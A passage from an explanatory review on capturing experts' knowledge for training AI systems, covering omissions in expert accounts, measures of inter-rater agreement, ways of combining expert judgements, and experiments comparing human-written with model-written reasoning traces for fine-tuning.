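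That explanation probably doesn't cover every gap. The checklist includes obtaining consent and checking the equipment, which a surgeon might leave out because they seem too obvious. The checklist also came from the same three surgeons, so a step that one surgeon seems to have left out could just be another's habit. And a single analyst did all the interviewing and coding.

Members of the same group later studied cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), they filmed three experts teaching it and interviewed three more surgeons before settling on a reference list of 46 items. While teaching, the experts left out an average of 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to carry out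 an action only 13 per cent of the time.

This study also found that experts described an average of 20 of the 46 items without prompting and 31 when an interviewer prompted them. Prompting recovered less than half of the missing items, and a third of the list was still absent. One expert's account is therefore likely to be incomplete even after a good interview. Sullivan and colleagues note that work in other fields recommends between two and five experts.

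*An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* repeats a common claim that medical experts fail to describe about 70 per cent of the decisions a task requires. The cricothyrotomy results agree, but they cover only five decisions and three experts who taught the procedure. The figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for intensivists. The two studies do establish that good teachers who are trying to be thorough can omit half of a procedure or more without realising it.

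### Whether the missing parts matter

Studies of training suggest that experts' omissions matter because learners can't always fill them in easily. A meta-analysis cited in *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* found that teaching based on cognitive task analysis had a large average benefit of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner taught this way would do better than about 81 per cent of the comparison group.

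Some of that benefit might come from better-designed lessons, because people who do a task analysis may also teach more carefully. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* tried to separate the two by analysing the content of both courses in an experiment. The task analysis produced more specific information, which accounted for more of the difference than how the designers presented it. Human students are only a loose guide to language models. A model has probably been trained on several textbooks on the procedure, but that won't help if the textbooks leave out the same automatic steps.

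Eliciting expert knowledge more completely takes a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analyzing one procedure, and they cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise captured. At that rate, capturing an hour of an intensivist's reasoning about one patient might take an analyst most of a week.

Quicker methods may do nearly as well for some purposes. In the late 1980s Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and colleagues compared structured interviews, think-aloud protocols, card sorting and laddering, in which the interviewer asks "how" and "why" questions to build a hierarchy of concepts. Think-aloud sessions took the most time to run and analyse and yielded the least knowledge, while sorting and laddering did well for the effort, even though the tasks seem artificial. But the comparisons used classification problems, which suit sorting, and they counted pieces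 of knowledge. Such a count leaves out the order in which an expert considers things, which a think-aloud protocol records and a reasoning trace needs.

### Accounts that are wrong, not just incomplete

An expert can also give a reason that played no part in the decision. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the right. The shoppers gave reasons such as the quality of the knit. None mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

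Even experienced experts may describe their own judgment inaccurately. Paul Slovic and colleagues asked stockbrokers how much weight they gave to different facts about a company, then compared the answers with the weights implied by their ratings. The longer brokers had worked in the business, the less accurate their accounts tended to be. Swaffield describes a related experiment by Berry and Broadbent, in which being able to describe a task did not help people perform it better.

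The builders of a sepsis alarm should handle omitted reasons and false reasons differently. If an intensivist forgets to mention respiratory rate, another expert or a good interviewer may supply it. But if she says she relies mainly on lactate when her past decisions follow respiratory rate, more questions may only produce a more elaborate story about lactate. The builders have to compare her account with her actual decisions, for example by showing her pairs of patients who differ in one measurement. A false reason is also harder for an inspector to spot in a training set than a missing one, because a fluent trace with the wrong reason looks complete.

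### Stated rules against rules learned from cases

If experts describe their knowledge badly, a program might do better by learning from their decisions. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky tested this in 1980 on soybean diseases. They obtained one set of diagnostic rules by interviewing plant pathologists. A learning program derived another set from records of about 300 diseased plants, each listing a diagnosis and 35 characteristics such as leaf spots and time of year. On several hundred other plants, the learned rules ranked the right disease first in about 97.6 per cent of cases, compared with 71.8 per cent for the experts' rules.

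The study is evidence only against asking experts to write out the decision rule themselves. The diseases suggested by the experts' rules included the right one about 97 per cent of the time, so the experts had mostly described the relevant signs but weighed them wrongly. The learning program also depended on expertise, since specialists had supplied the diagnoses and helped to choose the 35 headings.

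Psychologists had already found something similar with a simpler technique. Lewis Goldberg took 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that weighted and added the test scores to reproduce that clinician's judgements as closely as possible. Although the formulas were fitted only to the clinicians' judgements, they matched the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did, with an average correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.28 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

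The usual explanation is that the formula applies the clinician's policy more consistently, dropping much of the random variation that fatigue, mood or distraction adds to the clinician's judgement. Robyn Dawes found the same pattern in graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. A committee's ratings of applicants correlated at 0.19 with later ratings by the faculty, while a formula fitted to the committee's ratings correlated at 0.25.

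Dawes then tried formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each item counted for or against. These reached correlations of 0.30 for Goldberg's patients and 0.39 for the students, matching or beating the models of the judges. The judges' exact weights, which they would have found hardest to state, evidently added little. Knowing which items to consider and whether each counted for or against mattered more, and experts can usually say that. All these correlations are low, and a simple sum can't represent an exception such as the epidural. Still, the results suggest that intensivists should choose the measurements for the sepsis alarm and name the exceptions, while the builders estimate the weights from patient outcomes. Copying the intensivists' decisions instead would remove their random errors but keep any mistakes they share.

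### A language model that explains the experts

Goldberg's formulas could imitate a judge, but a novice could learn little from them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study from the University of Minnesota, tested whether a language model could observe experts at work and write down what they know.

The task was to respond to a child's arithmetic mistake. An earlier research team had collected 700 online tutoring conversations with first- to fifth-grade pupils, each ending in a mistake, along with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's alternative for each. The team had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and condensed their answers into three steps: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind that strategy. These steps served as the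 experts' stated guidance.

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, the model also wrote guidance without access to the conversations, and guidance based on them but limited to three steps.

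The researchers then recruited 100 people with no experience of maths tutoring for each of five groups. One group received no guidance, and each of the others received one version of it. After exclusions, 85 to 99 people remained in each group. Everyone replied to five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how much the experts' replies outscored the novices' on average.

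| Guidance | People | Gap to experts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Stated by experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| Model, no conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Model, conversations, three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| Model, conversations, free format | 91 | −0.09 |

The free-format guidance narrowed the gap by 0.52 points more than the experts' own guidance did, which is statistically significant. The margin of error on the final gap runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so the result does not establish that the novices equaled the experts. In a separate test where GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, the free-format guidance beat the experts' guidance by 0.25 points.

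The advantage was mostly in tone. Novices with the free-format guidance scored 0.82 points better on caring than those with the experts' guidance. The difference in usefulness was not significant, and the overall average implies that it was only about 0.2 points. Around 60 per cent of the replies in the free-format group opened with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try". Expert tutors probably know how to give encouragement. Their framework included it, but as one option in a long list, whereas the model's guidance was to begin with it.

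Format may therefore explain part of the result. When Cho and colleagues limited the model to three steps, its guidance did no better than the experts'. Length alone was not enough, since nine-step guidance written without conversations also failed to beat the experts'. The novices needed guidance that both drew on evidence from real conversations and came in a form they could follow.

Another comparison better supports the idea that the model had learned something about teaching maths. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, the free-format guidance scored 0.40 points higher on usefulness than general tips from a college's tutoring website, and 0.60 higher than a second set of general tips. The website's tips did about as well overall as the free-format guidance, and better on caring. The conversations still seem to have contributed something specific to arithmetic, although the study doesn't show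 that the experts couldn't have stated it.

The scores need some caution because the same model wrote the guidance and graded the results. As a check, eight experienced human tutors rated 40 of the replies. Their ranking correlated with the model's at 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more for learning. Grading by a model from another company gave similar results. When Cho and colleagues repeated the full GPT-4o test with two newer Claude models, guidance from conversations again scored higher than the experts' guidance. With an older and weaker model, the experts' guidance scored higher.

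The comparison with the unguided group is also slightly uneven. The researchers excluded people who could not recall which steps their guidance contained, a test that people without guidance could hardly fail. The unguided group lost one member, while the guided groups lost between six and fifteen each. The researchers did not measure whether any child learned more.

A hospital could try the same approach with its records of intensivists' decisions, but those records are less complete. A tutoring transcript contains most of what the tutor knew and did, while a chart omits much of what a doctor saw at the bedside. A model asked to explain the doctor's decision might therefore invent a plausible reason from whatever the chart includes. Checking that reason would again require comparing it with decisions the model had not seen.

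### Questioning an expert to produce reasoning traces

In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) return to interviewing experts, this time to produce reasoning traces for training language models. They argue that experts who write alone leave out the hesitations and rejected options that a model could learn from. They therefore pair the domain expert with a knowledge engineer, a skilled questioner who knows the field well enough to follow the expert but not well enough to share the expert's assumptions.

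The engineer and the expert agree on a topic and then talk, as equals, about one of the expert's decisions. The engineer asks about any missing steps. After the expert finishes a line of argument, the engineer may change a fact the expert took for granted and ask what would follow. This resembles the "what if" stage of the critical decision method. Afterwards the pair transcribe the recording, keep the hesitations and corrections, discard fragments with gaps in the reasoning, remove the engineer's questions and divide the rest into separate traces. Zou and Xu estimate that an hour of conversation yields 10 to 20 traces, with far less work than a full cognitive task analysis requires.

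They tested the protocol on judgements about fiction, taking the roles of engineer and expert themselves. The expert wrote 20 traces alone, and the pair produced another 20 through dialogue. Three language models then scored all 40 from 1 to 5 on five qualities, without being told which method had produced each one.

The dialogue traces scored much higher for naturalness than the written ones, 4.80 against 1.30. But the scoring guide defined naturalness by signs of trial and error, hesitation and self-correction, which the protocol deliberately preserves and writers normally delete. The expert did not dictate any traces alone, so the difference could be entirely due to speaking instead of writing, rather than to the engineer's questions.

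The other scores are more relevant to what experts leave out. For completeness of reasoning, the dialogue traces averaged 2.91 and the written ones 2.63, a difference that could easily be chance. For making hidden assumptions explicit, the dialogue traces scored 2.85 and the written ones 2.88. The written traces scored higher on information for their length, 4.07 against 3.02. The experiment had 20 traces of each kind and the judges barely agreed on completeness, so it could have missed a modest benefit from dialogue. It did not include training a model on the traces.

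There is evidence that dialogue produces traces that read more like live thought, at least for one expert discussing fiction, but not yet that these traces contain more of what the expert knows. A stronger test would have several experts dictate alone as well as in dialogue, and count omissions against a checklist drawn up by other experts, as the cricothyrotomy researchers did. For a sepsis alarm, the test would also have to compare the doctors' stated reasons with their decisions, because hesitation can make a wrong reason sound more sincere.

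## How far experts agree, and how their judgements are combined

Even when an interviewer questions one intensivist well, a colleague may judge the same patient differently. Developers who collect labels from several doctors need to know how often this happens, and then decide which judgement the model should learn.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases to which two experts give the same label. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Two doctors who nearly always answer "no sepsis" will agree most of the time, even if the few patients they each diagnose with sepsis are different.

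Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is (*P* − *C*)/(1 − *C*), where *P* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each doctor uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. In this invented example, two doctors label 100 charts from intensive care and 100 from a general ward.

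| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Both say sepsis | 40 | 5 |
| Only the first doctor says sepsis | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second doctor says sepsis | 10 | 10 |
| Neither says sepsis | 40 | 75 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 74.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Two doctors on a ward review the same 100 charts, and each finds sepsis in 15. By chance alone, they would both say yes in 2.25 per cent of cases (0.15 × 0.15) and both say no in 72.25 per cent (0.85 × 0.85), for a total agreement of 74.5 per cent. Their actual agreement of 80 per cent is only slightly better, and they agree on only five of the 25 patients that either of them suspects of having sepsis.

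In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marked language models' answers to clinical questions. When they marked answers from two small models, most of which were wrong, their raw agreement was high but their chance-corrected agreement was lower.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger groups. It takes the share of expert pairs that agree on each case, averages this over all cases, and corrects for chance agreement using the overall frequency of each label.

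### Eleven consultants, eleven models

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) studied how disagreement between doctors affects models trained on their judgements. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow rated the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record held six measurements, including heart rate, oxygen saturation and adrenaline dose. The consultants' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.383.

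The researchers trained a separate random forest on each consultant's labels and ran all eleven models on 2,600 records from an outside dataset. Half the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Agreement was slightly higher for patients about to die than for those about to leave.

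Some of this disagreement seems to come from differing standards rather than carelessness. Two of the consultants applied their own standards consistently enough for a model to reproduce their labels fairly well. But one put 3 per cent of patients in the middle category and 10 per cent in the most severe, while the other put 37 per cent in the middle and 2 per cent in the most severe. Agreement between the models trained on their labels was low, with a kappa of 0.27.

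A majority vote did not help much. A model trained on the majority label of all eleven consultants scored 0.254 on the outside records, where the score is roughly the share of records classified correctly. When the researchers used only the consultants whose labels a model could reproduce well, the score rose to 0.438. Sylolypavan and colleagues therefore recommend checking how "learnable" each expert's labels are before combining them.

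That check can catch an expert who labels erratically, but it also favours simple rules, whether or not they are right. For example, a model could perfectly predict the ratings of a consultant who rated every patient B. The test was also rough, because the consultants had rated how ill each patient was, but the researchers counted an A as correct only if the patient was about to leave, and an E only if the patient was about to die. With just 60 training records, the small sample probably also caused some of the disagreement between models.

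### Doctors grading language models

In more recent studies, doctors grade a language model's written answers. HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI, includes physicians' verdicts on whether a model's reply meets particular criteria, such as making an emergency referral. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases. They judged that the reply met the criterion 77 per cent of the time, so two of them would agree by chance in about 65 per cent of cases, which puts kappa a little under 0.4. GPT-4.1, the model OpenAI used as an automatic grader, agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

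Differences in how harshly individual physicians graded accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, and discarding the votes of seven outliers hardly changed the rate of disagreement. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 per cent of cases where a separate panel had found missing context or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4 per cent where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself and 13.2 per cent where there was no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree on how a reply should handle an open medical question. Still, these categories explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing details would probably leave most of the disagreement in place.

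Agreement can be much higher when the task is structured. *MedConsultBench* (2026) reports kappas of 0.73 to 0.86 for labels such as a patient's core diagnosis and illness severity. When annotators disagreed about whether a risk factor was essential, it counted as essential if a guideline listed it.

Psychiatrists who rated replies to people in distress agreed far less. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists score 360 model replies on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session in which they practised together. The researchers measured the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. (It also falls when the replies are all of similar quality, so it may exaggerate the disagreement.)

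The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that a good reply had to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. In 163 of the 170 cases where the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2, and averaging those scores gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

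Jafari and colleagues regard this conflict as irreducible. But a rubric that stated whether an explicit reminder was necessary might remove much of the difference in scores, even if the psychiatrists still disagreed about the rule. Someone would have to choose that rule, and three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is in the profession.

### Majority votes and shared mistakes

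Majority voting removes many of the mistakes experts make independently but none of those they share, so its value depends on the proportion of each. Suppose three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another. All three are right in 51.2 per cent of cases (0.8³) and exactly two are right in 38.4 per cent (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time.

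Now suppose the three are doctors who trained together, and their training leads them all to the same wrong answer on certain cases, such as sepsis without a fever. Their mistakes on all other cases are independent, and each doctor is still right 80 per cent of the time overall.

| Cases with a shared mistake | Two experts agree | Majority of three is right | Limit for any number of such experts |
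|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 89.6% | 100% |
| 10% | 82% | 86.9% | 90% |
| 15% | 91% | 84.2% | 85% |
| 20% | 100% | 80.0% | 80% |

When experts make the same mistakes on 15 per cent of cases, more than half of the gain from voting disappears. Agreement also rises, from 68 to 91 per cent, so builders who judged their experts by agreement alone would prefer the group whose majority is wrong more often.

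### Letting the experts talk

A vote also can't recover a sign that most of the experts missed. In adjudication, experts label each case separately and then discuss their disagreements until they agree. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, tried this with photographs of the retina, which doctors use to look for eye damage caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists working alone each detected between 74.4 and 82.1 per cent of the cases they later agreed were moderate or worse. Their majority vote detected 88.1 per cent, and they identified the remaining 11.9 per cent only through discussion.

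The same three specialists set the final grades, so these figures don't prove that discussion made the grading more accurate. However, many of the corrections had identifiable causes. Some specialists had mistaken dust spots or lens artefacts for lesions, and the three had started with slightly different boundaries between grades.

Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time, so the researchers used it on only a small part of their data. They trained a model on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades. They used a further 3,737 adjudicated images, about 0.2 per cent as many, to choose settings such as image resolution and network design. The new model's AUC for moderate or worse disease was 0.986, compared with 0.942 for its predecessor. The new model also had more training data, sharper images and a newer design, so the adjudicated images don't account for all of the improvement.

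The adjudicated grades also made progress easier to measure. Higher image resolution raised the AUC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when Krause and colleagues tested against adjudicated grades, but by less than 1 per cent when they tested against majority votes. With only the noisier majority votes, they might have missed the improvement. A hospital with few expert hours could therefore do well to use them on the cases it uses for tuning and testing.

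Discussion has its own risks. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) warns that junior experts may defer to senior ones, that a forceful personality may dominate, and that a group seeking consensus tends to become overconfident. Two established methods deal with these risks differently. Both are mainly for estimating uncertain quantities, such as how many patients with a given set of signs will need a ventilator.

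In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over two or more rounds. A formula, such as a plain average, then combines the final answers. Anonymity protects junior experts but limits how fully the group can debate its reasons.

The Sheffield method relies on discussion under a trained facilitator, usually with four to eight experts:

1. The experts review a dossier of evidence and agree on exactly what they are estimating.
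2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median, then the quartiles, which divide the possibilities into four equally likely ranges.
3. The facilitator reveals all the answers, and the experts explain their differences.
4. The group agrees on the judgement that a rational, impartial observer would reach after hearing the discussion.

The facilitator records the arguments in writing, without names, so an inspector could see the reasons behind a number. O'Hagan, who helped develop the Sheffield method, accepts that nobody can say which method is most accurate. A fair trial would have to assign many real experts to methods at random and test them on many questions whose answers later became known.

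### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's classical model combines experts' judgements without discussion among them, and gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. These questions come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers or will learn them. For each question, an expert states a median and a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time.

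If these judgements are sound, 5 per cent of true values should fall below the range, 45 per cent between its lower end and the median, 45 per cent between the median and the upper end, and 5 per cent above the range. Let *p* be these expected shares, *s* the actual shares and *N* the number of questions. The quantity 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*) grows as the actual shares diverge from the expected ones. The expert's statistical accuracy is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance.

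Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first expert, one true value falls below the stated range, four fall in the lower middle part and five in the upper middle part, which gives a statistical accuracy score of 0.68. The second expert gives much narrower ranges, but three true values fall below them and three above, for a score of about 0.002. The model multiplies each score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are. If that measure is 0.5 for the first expert and 2 for the second, the products are 0.34 and 0.004, so the overconfident expert has almost no influence. The model gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off.

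Experts are often poorly calibrated. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation Using the Classical Model to Validate Experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the model's weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies. The model's weights scored higher in 32 studies on the questions used to set them, but that test favours them. The researchers also set the weights on 80 per cent of the questions and tested them on the rest. The model's weights then scored higher in 26 studies, a result that chance would produce about once in a thousand times. Their average advantage in the combined score fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4. On the held-out questions, the model's combinations were less statistically accurate than the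 equally weighted ones but about twice as informative. That isn't obviously a good trade for a safety-critical system, where a range that is too narrow can do more harm than one that is too wide.

An earlier test by Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, and Cooke's weights did better in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased. Suppose a coin lands on each side equally often, and one expert gives heads an 80 per cent chance while another gives it 20 per cent. The experts deserve equal weight, which makes their combined forecast 50 per cent. But if the test leaves out one tail, the first expert seems better and gets four times the weight, so the forecast for the missing tail drops to 32 per cent. Leaving out a head lowers the forecast for that head in the same way, so the weights look bad every time.

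Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that valid measures of expertise are too hard to construct for unequal weights to bring much benefit. Cooke (2015), in a reply of the same title, countered that they had left out a large body of public data on how experts perform. Those data address only part of the objection. As O'Hagan points out, the tests use experts' performance on some calibration questions to predict their performance on others, and never check the unknown quantities that the experts were hired to estimate. This problem is acute for a sepsis alarm. No test can confirm sepsis, so the alarm's builders would have to ask doctors about something measurable, such as a patient's lactate level in six hours, and the doctor who forecasts lactate best may not be the best at recognising sepsis.

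The case for asking experts for ranges is stronger than the case for weighting experts by performance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, drew on 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Compared with simply averaging the experts' medians, combining their full distributions with equal weights improved predictions by 46 per cent, and adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65 per cent. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, suggests that averaging single-number estimates does worse because they are sometimes so far off that their average may never settle, however many experts contribute. Cooke and his collaborators produced most of this evidence, so independent tests would be valuable.

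### What to record when experts disagree

Builders can keep every expert's label instead of reducing them to one answer. If three doctors out of five say a patient has sepsis, builders can train the model to predict 60 per cent. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that keeping every label also helps in testing, because testers can then tell a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of doctors.

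*Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping* (2026) tested a model on videos of children, which five experts had labelled. The researchers reported the model's scores under several definitions of a correct answer, and the stricter ones left out cases where the experts were divided. Builders of a safety-critical system should also report results under both stricter and looser definitions, since the divided cases may be the ones where the system most needs testing.

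A three-to-two split can have several causes, and each calls for different records.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake or missing information | The experts agree once they recheck the chart or see the missing result | The original and corrected labels, the reason for the change, and what each expert had seen |
| Unclear definition | They agree on the facts but draw the line in different places | The clarified definition, its date, and which cases they relabelled |
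| Real uncertainty | They still disagree after seeing the same evidence and discussing it | Each expert's probability, and any later outcome |
| Differing values | They agree on the probabilities but recommend different actions | The probability and the recommended action separately, each expert's reasons, and who chose the policy |

Builders can detect some mistakes by giving an expert the same chart twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time. Nobody has done this with HealthBench, so its data can't show whether physicians who disagree hold different views or would change their minds on another day.

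Differences in values are harder to label. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians judged whether clinical choices promoted or violated particular values, and pairs of physicians agreed 59 per cent of the time on average. They rarely took opposite sides, since in 83 per cent of disagreements one physician thought the choice promoted or violated a value and the other considered it neutral.

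Suppose two intensivists both put a patient's chance of sepsis at 30 per cent, but one would start antibiotics and the other would wait. If the builders record only "treat" and "wait", they will train the model on an apparent disagreement about the patient, when the doctors actually disagree about how much risk justifies treatment. If they record the 30 per cent separately, the hospital can set the alarm threshold as a matter of policy. As Díaz and Smith note, experts bring their own values even to labels that builders treat as objective, so the record should also name the people who set the threshold. An inspector could then question that choice without reviewing every label again.

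## Training on experts' written reasoning: controlled experiments

A hospital that has recorded its intensivists' reasons still has to find out whether a model learns anything useful from them. Several research teams have studied this question by training copies of the same model on reasoning from different sources. Most of these experiments have been in mathematics, where reasoning written by people has usually worked less well than reasoning from another model.

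### How training on traces works

Fine-tuning on traces is ordinary next-token prediction on examples that each contain a problem, a reasoning trace and an answer. The log loss is the sum of −ln *p* over the tokens of the trace and answer, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. If a trace has 3,000 tokens and the answer has five, nearly all of the loss comes from the trace, which includes the author's phrasing as well as the reasoning steps.

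A larger model usually generates the reasoning traces. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes this as attractive because a large model can supply well-formed traces in bulk, and a smaller one can learn from them without reinforcement learning.

A fair test of experts' written reasoning changes who wrote the reasoning and keeps the problems, the number of examples, their length and the base model the same. *CheXthought* (2026) comes close to this design. It trained versions of one chest X-ray model on radiologists' reasoning, on GPT-5.2's reasoning about the same images, and on ordinary radiology reports.

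Another useful control is a model trained on the answers alone. *MERLIN-DDx* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on model-written diagnostic reasoning beat every untuned model in the comparison, including one with 70 billion parameters. But fine-tuning also teaches a model the task and the output format, so the researchers trained other copies on the same cases with the reasoning removed, which let them tell how much the reasoning contributed.

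### Fifty problems, written up four times

The most direct comparison of human and model authors comes from Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, a project led by Nvidia. They took 50 competition-level problems from an online mathematics forum and asked volunteers to solve them. The volunteers were former competition problem solvers who had become students, professors and engineers. They produced four versions of their solutions:

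1. They wrote down their thinking in great detail, without imitating the style of reasoning models (models that write long, exploratory traces before they answer).
2. They divided each solution into marked phases, including a "But wait..." where an approach ran into trouble.
3. They added a phase that tried special cases or a much simpler problem first.
4. They rearranged the steps into the order in which someone might discover them.

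The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, separately on each version. They also fine-tuned it on 50 traces for the same problems from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. Each trained model attempted 256 competition problems 64 times. The table shows each model's average accuracy on a single attempt and its accuracy when only its most common answer to each problem was scored.

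| Training data | Average length (tokens) | Single attempt | Most common of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3 | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4, model-edited from instructions | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Version 4, model-edited from instructions and examples | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
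| Reasoning model | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

Even the best human-written version raised scores little more than prompting alone. Without fine-tuning, the base model scored 5.4 per cent on single attempts when its prompt included 20 of the reasoning model's traces. The volunteers' work compares better on most-common-answer scores, where Version 1 reached 15.2 per cent, close to the 16.1 per cent of a specialised mathematics model more than twice the size. The model trained on Version 1 could often find the right answer but did so unreliably, which is a serious fault in a high-assurance system.

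Du and colleagues suggest that people usually write up a solution after finding it, so they put conclusions before the steps that led to them. Similarly, the surgeons left out half of a procedure when they taught it. The volunteers wrote version 4 to correct this problem, but it did no better. Perhaps they could not reconstruct the order in which they had found the steps, or order was never the main problem. The researchers also blame differences in style between the volunteers, which may keep a model from learning well from only 50 examples. One model's edits made the structure more consistent and also raised single-attempt accuracy, which offers some support for this explanation.

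Further experiments with the reasoning model's traces ruled out several simpler explanations. Fifty traces with wrong final answers produced a score of 21.2 per cent, slightly higher than the score from correct ones. Traces averaging about 2,400 tokens, shorter than any of the volunteers' versions, produced 19.7 per cent. Removing the ten most common phrases such as "but wait" lowered the score only to 18.7 per cent. This last result weakens the case for the BC Protocol, the interview method whose main measured advantage was that its traces preserved an expert's hesitations. Those hesitations may be a by-product of exploring a problem and have little value on their own.

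The experiment used only one base model and one set of training settings. The researchers chose these settings by searching for the best performance, and the settings may suit a model's traces better than people's. The reasoning model's traces also did not produce the same change in versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Still, a gap of 14 percentage points is too large to be due to chance.

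### Model-written reasoning with wrong answers

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, found the same ordering with smaller models and much larger training sets. They started with standard problem sets that included human solutions. A larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, attempted each problem up to 64 times, and the researchers selected one attempt with the right answer and one with a wrong answer where they could. For some tests, the larger model also paraphrased the human solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no detail. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

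| Model trained | Test | Human | Model, right answers | Model, wrong answers | Human, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Competition maths | 17 | 23 | 19 | 20 |
| Gemma 9B | Competition maths | 30 | 34 | 32 | 37 |
| Gemma 2B | School maths | 29 | 38 | 40 | – |
| Llama 8B | School maths | 39 | 58 | 59 | – |
| Gemma 2B | Programming | 22 | 29 | 26 | 28 |
| Llama 8B | Programming | 40 | 49 | 43 | 45 |
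| Qwen 1.5B | Programming | 28 | 47 | 45 | 46 |

The smallest differences deserve little weight, because a two-point lead on the 500-problem competition test is only ten problems, and the researchers reported each model's best score during training. The larger gaps are harder to dismiss. Gemma 2B already solved 17 per cent of the competition problems before any fine-tuning, with four worked examples in its prompt, so training on the human solutions seems to have added nothing. Qwen 1.5B is an exception, as it gained little from any fine-tuning on ordinary maths because it was already good at it.

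A trace with a wrong answer can teach something because most of it may be right. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer traces from the larger model and found only minor problems in six. Four of ten right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed, and checking only the final answer would have missed this. In one, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses. It counted some combinations twice and missed others, but reached the correct total of nine by luck.

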